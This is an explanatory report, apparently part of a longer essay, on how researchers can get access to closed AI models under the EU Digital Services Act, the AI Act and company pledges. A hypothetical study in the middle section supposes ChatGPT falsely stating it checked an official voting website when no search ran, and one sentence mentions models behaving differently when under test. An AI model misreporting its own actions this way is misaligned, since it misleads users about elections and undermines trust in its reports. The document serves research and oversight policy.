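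Zhang and Yang distinguish three things that can go wrong when a judge changes. It can become harsher or more lenient across the board, which researchers can correct by calibration. It can rank the items differently, so they have to grade everything again. Or it can stop telling good work from bad, as Mistral-Small 3.2 did, in which case they should not use it. A single formula for converting old scores into new ones removed less than 8% of the differences on individual items, so calibration alone would have left most of them.

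Researchers who use closed AI models can test a model on the same essays before and after an update, whereas those who work with wearables cannot have a watch record the same night's sleep twice. The essay-grading study had each model grade the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection to check that it had not changed. Regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. A team can therefore catch many silent changes for very little money if it saved the first set of grades.

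If a check reveals that the judge has changed, the team still cannot get the old version back, so it should keep the essays or answers as well as the grades, as researchers with gene chips kept the signal from each probe. Another team can then regrade everything with an open-weight judge and archive a copy of that judge with the results. The new grades may differ from the old ones, but later researchers will be able to reproduce them.

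## Rules and promises on researchers' access to closed models

From January 2027, researchers will have a legal right to some of OpenAI's data about ChatGPT if they are studying risks in the EU. For most other closed models, they will still depend on what each company offers. They may also depend on what OpenAI offers for much of ChatGPT, because lawyers disagree about how much of it the right covers.

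### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results "in any format", according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. A written answer can therefore count as a search result. According to the Commission's press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to questions "including by searching the web".

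The decision was unsurprising. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission had treated ChatGPT as an ordinary search engine, with lighter duties, since 2024. Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations in court, but OpenAI did not contest the "hybrid service" description, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*.

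By OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT is far above the threshold of 45 million monthly users. OpenAI reported 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. Its latest figure, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September, 54% more than a year earlier. These figures cover only people who used ChatGPT's search features, so its total must be higher.

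OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the new duties. It must assess and reduce the risks of its service, pay for a yearly audit, publish a repository of the advertisements it shows, and give researchers data under Article 40.

Article 40 could already apply to some AI products because they belong to services that the Commission had designated earlier. Harrington and Vermeulen mention that AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Microsoft for data on how the public used Copilot, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The groups made the request in early 2024, more than a year before the vetted route opened, so no regulator could yet approve it.

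### Whether the right covers the rest of ChatGPT

ChatGPT automatically determines whether a question needs a web search, so users no longer have to select a search mode. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT ran a search for 46% of queries. One answer in a conversation may draw on current websites while the next relies only on what the model learned in training.

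The legal scholar Joan Barata argued in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA* that only some ChatGPT features are search in the strict sense. On that reading, OpenAI would owe researchers data about the 46% and perhaps nothing about the rest. A cross-party group of EU lawmakers had already raised the problem in December 2025, when they asked the Commission whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps in the rules, MLex reported.

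Lorente and Gardhouse take the opposite view, that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it doesn't search, because its developers trained it on much of the internet and people ask it the questions they would ask Google. This describes well how people use the product, but it strains a definition that refers to searches of websites. The recital of the EU's AI Act that they cite says a chatbot may count as a search engine "to the extent that" it performs such searches, which favours Barata.

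A middle position relies on the Act's requirement that OpenAI assess risks from its service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be one of those systems. This is probably the strongest argument for wide coverage, because it does not require anyone to call an ordinary chat a search, and the Commission claims powers over "any related system" where applicable in its press release. But Vermeulen and Lemoine also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking features and not for its messages, so a designation need not cover a whole app.

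The designation names "ChatGPT" without further detail, and Marco Bassini of Tilburg University concludes in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the question is still open. He also has a more basic doubt about whether the Act fits ChatGPT, because the Act regulates intermediaries, which pass on what other people have written, and ChatGPT composes most of its own text. OpenAI could use this argument in court to challenge a regulator's order to hand over data.

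Nobody has settled whether researchers can ask about the underlying model either. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that researchers can study it as a source of risk, from its training data to the way it ranks sources. Older versions are harder to include. GPT-4o, for example, is now available only through the API, which the designation does not mention. A regulator might accept a request for records from the period when ChatGPT still ran on GPT-4o, but a team that wanted to study the API version would have to show that it was a related system.

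### A hypothetical study of misalignment

An AI system is misaligned when it behaves in ways its developers or users did not intend, for instance by misleading them. Suppose a team at a Belgian university suspects that ChatGPT sometimes states that it has checked an official website about voting rules when it has run no search. The team wants to know how often and why this happens, and whether an update made it more common.

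Research on false information about voting fits Article 40 because such information is a risk to elections, one of the systemic risks in the Act. Many other questions about misalignment would not fit so easily. For example, researchers studying whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be under test would struggle to show that this already creates a systemic risk in the EU.

| What the team wants | Route | Likely result |
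|---|---|---|
| Answers to its own test questions | Public data | Depends on whether answers written on request count as public data |
| Records of when a search ran, with the date and model version | Vetted | Good prospects, if the regulator accepts that the chat function is covered |
| Real conversations that contain the false statement | Vetted | Possible in a secure computer system, or as totals that OpenAI calculates |
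| OpenAI's test results and change log for each update | Vetted | Plausible, but OpenAI may object that they are confidential |
| The model's internal calculations | Vetted | Probably refused |
| New answers from a retired version | Neither | Refused, because this is a request to run a model |

The team can start by typing questions into ChatGPT without anyone's approval, but to ask thousands of them it would use a program. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the public-data route covers whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. If that includes answers, then under the Commission's reasoning about X's ban on scraping, OpenAI should not be able to forbid eligible researchers to collect them automatically. OpenAI could reply that an answer, unlike a public post, does not exist until someone asks for it. If regulators agreed, the public-data route would offer this team very little.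 It might cover the public descriptions of custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users have adapted for a purpose), and the advertising repository will be open to everyone anyway.

The vetted route is more promising for the records of when a search ran. These records resemble the engagement histories and test results that the Commission's detailed rules list as examples, and OpenAI could supply them without names. The conversations are much more sensitive. OpenAI could search them with its own software and report only totals, but the team would depend on the company's code, as the academics on the 2020 Facebook election project largely did.

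The dispute over coverage could ruin even the part of the study that looks easiest. Suppose the team asks ChatGPT 1,000 questions, and it runs a search for 460 of them. In 54 of the other 540 answers, it falsely states that it checked a website, so the true rate is 5.4%. If the right covers only answers that involved a search, the regulator can order records about only the 460, and none of those can contain the false statement. The team could reasonably argue that an answer presented as the result of a search should count as a search, but it would be asking a regulator to accept that argument in one of the first cases about a chatbot.

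The team's last question, why the model does this, would probably fail on any reading of Article 40. To answer it, researchers would need to see the calculations the model performs as it writes. Companies do not normally keep these, so OpenAI could object that it does not have the data. Running the model again could produce them, but that would be an experiment, and Article 40 gives access only to data.

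Time is also a problem. If the team applied on the first working day of January 2027, the Irish regulator's 80 working days would end in late April. If OpenAI asked for mediation and every step took the maximum time allowed, the process would last until about the end of July, not counting time for objections and replies. OpenAI will have shut down the dated versions of GPT-4o by then, so the team could not test them through the API while it waited.

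### What the AI Act gives outsiders

The EU also has an AI Act, which requires companies that make general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them. If a model may pose "systemic risk", which the Act defines separately from the Digital Services Act, the company must also assess the risks and look for flaws by trying to make the model misbehave, a practice called red teaming.

These duties mainly benefit regulators. The EU's AI Office enforces them, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An appointed expert may get deeper access than any vetted researcher, but works on the regulator's questions. Researchers cannot apply under the AI Act for data or access to a model. Harrington and Vermeulen concluded in 2024 that the Act "falls short of spelling out minimum conditions" for outside scrutiny. Researchers do get a public summary from the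 company of the content used to train the model. The Belgian team might learn from this whether the training data included official websites, but not why the model invents visits to them.

The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 to accompany the Act goes further. Companies that sign it promise to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test and publish within stated rules. Signing is voluntary, and the company selects the evaluators.

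The designation of ChatGPT therefore lets researchers apply to a regulator with their own questions, which the AI Act does not. According to the law firm note on Mondaq, the two sets of duties "do not map neatly" onto each other. The AI Act concerns the model and the other law concerns the service, and the Belgian team needs to study both.

### Structured access

Researchers had been asking for better access than the ordinary API gives long before the designation. Structured access is controlled access that gives researchers more than other customers get, without handing over the model's weights. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published studies and interviewed AI researchers to learn how much access different kinds of research need. They sorted access into five kinds, and the last column of the table shows how each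 applies to the hypothetical study.

| Kind of access | What researchers can do | What the Belgian team could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send questions automatically and, ideally, see the probability of each possible next word | How often the false statement appears |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | Whether a little extra training removes the behaviour |
| Inspecting | Read the model's internal numbers as it answers | Whether the model registers that no search ran |
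| Modifying | Change those numbers | Whether changing them stops the false statement |
| Background information | See training data, earlier snapshots and related models | When the behaviour first appeared |

Commercial APIs mostly provide the first kind and sometimes the second. Bucknall and Trager found that this was enough for many evaluations, which only measure what a model does. Research into why models behave as they do often needs full internal access, and some interviewees had dropped projects because they could not get it. This was most common in studies of behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, for which no open model could be substituted.

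Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a "research API" for trusted researchers. It would let them see which version was answering, view word probabilities, fine-tune models, compare families of related models, and keep using old versions after newer ones came out. This continued access would have saved the Codex studies. The proposal relied on companies to adopt it, and it did not include full access to a model's internals as a core feature, although Bucknall and Trager thought this could become essential if methods for studying internals matured.

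### What companies promised

Harrington and Vermeulen's report for the Mozilla Foundation describes the access companies gave researchers as of August 2024. It covers OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection, and draws on interviews with researchers. Some companies offered cheaper API access to researchers who applied, and some invited outside experts to test models before release. The experts mostly worked on the companies' priorities, such as biological weapons risks, and under strict confidentiality. Researchers often could not access the base model (the model before it is trained to follow instructions) or study the filters separately, so they could not tell which part of the product had caused a result.

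A company could also suspend a researcher for doing the research. Testing whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice means asking for dangerous advice, which usually breaks the terms of service. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow stated rules. Researchers need both protections. Facebook never sued the NYU team behind the Ad Observatory, but it disabled their accounts. Harrington and Vermeulen judged that existing safe harbours might not stop legal risk from discouraging research, and that few companies offered adequate ways to appeal a suspension.

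Their last recommendation, addressed to policymakers, was a structured access programme run by an independent body, so that companies would no longer choose who studied them. Meta's Content Library has an independent first reviewer, but Meta wrote the eligibility rules. An outside reviewer therefore does not make a programme independent unless it also controls the rules.

Voluntary promises to governments had a mixed record too. In 2023, five companies agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government research body, test their advanced models before release. Harrington and Vermeulen report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then released new models without giving it access. The companies reportedly worried about setting a precedent for other countries, and said the institute had not explained its tests clearly enough. Google and Anthropic later allowed some tests before full release.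 University teams can expect more trouble getting access than this government body had.

By late 2026 companies were offering some kinds of access that the 2024 report had not described. OpenAI has its two tiers for "approved defenders" in computer security, and Anthropic lets people request access to the retired Claude Opus 3. The biggest promise is to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and committed Anthropic to accepting them, according to the news agency ANI. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

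Embedded evaluators might eventually see far more than vetted researchers can, possibly including unreleased models and internal calculations. They could answer the Belgian team's last question if they chose to. But the pledge is for evaluators, so it does little for a sociologist or a doctor with a question about ChatGPT. As in the 2020 Facebook election project, the company would probably control what the outsiders could see. The value of the new pledges will therefore depend on written rules like that project's, and above all on whether evaluators can publish findings the company dislikes.

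### Promise and right compared

| | Company's promise | Article 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Whoever meets the company's criteria | Anyone who meets the legal conditions and studies systemic risks in the EU |
| Who decides | The company | For internal data, the Irish regulator. For public data, OpenAI, though the Commission and courts can overrule it |
| Notice before access ends | Whatever the company gives | The regulator's request sets the dates for supplying data, but the company may retire a model at any time |
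| What happens on breach | Mostly bad publicity | Court orders and fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

A company can withdraw access that it has only promised, as Meta did when it closed CrowdTangle. The tool's users had no right to it, and neither their appeals nor the Commission's objections delayed the closure. The Content Library, which Meta built because of Article 40, has lasted, but it admits fewer kinds of people. Article 40 was already in force when CrowdTangle closed, and it did not prevent the closure. Similarly, OpenAI could probably retire a model the day after a regulator approved a study of it, as long as it still supplied the records.

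X's case gives less reason to expect quick access. X's duty to share public data began in August 2023, but the Commission did not accept its compliance plan until July 2026, almost three years later. If OpenAI resisted for as long, researchers would get their data at the end of 2029, when most of the models now in ChatGPT will probably be gone. Democracy Reporting International got a court order against X within weeks, but that was for public posts before an election. A court might find it harder to decide quickly whether a chatbot's answers are public data.

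A company can approve a researcher in an afternoon if it wants to, while an application under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act can take months. For a team that only needs to query a current model, free credits from the company are therefore probably more useful. The legal right matters more for records that a company would rather keep to itself, such as records of how often its chatbot misleads people about elections.

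The penalties may also be weaker in practice than the rules suggest. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul its €120 million fine, and the US Justice Department has applied to intervene in support of X, according to Gulf News' *Washington backs X in landmark challenge to EU digital services fine*. Meanwhile, X has promised researchers wider access, with an independent audit of the changes. OpenAI is also American, so the Commission could expect similar opposition from the US government if it fined OpenAI for refusing researchers access.
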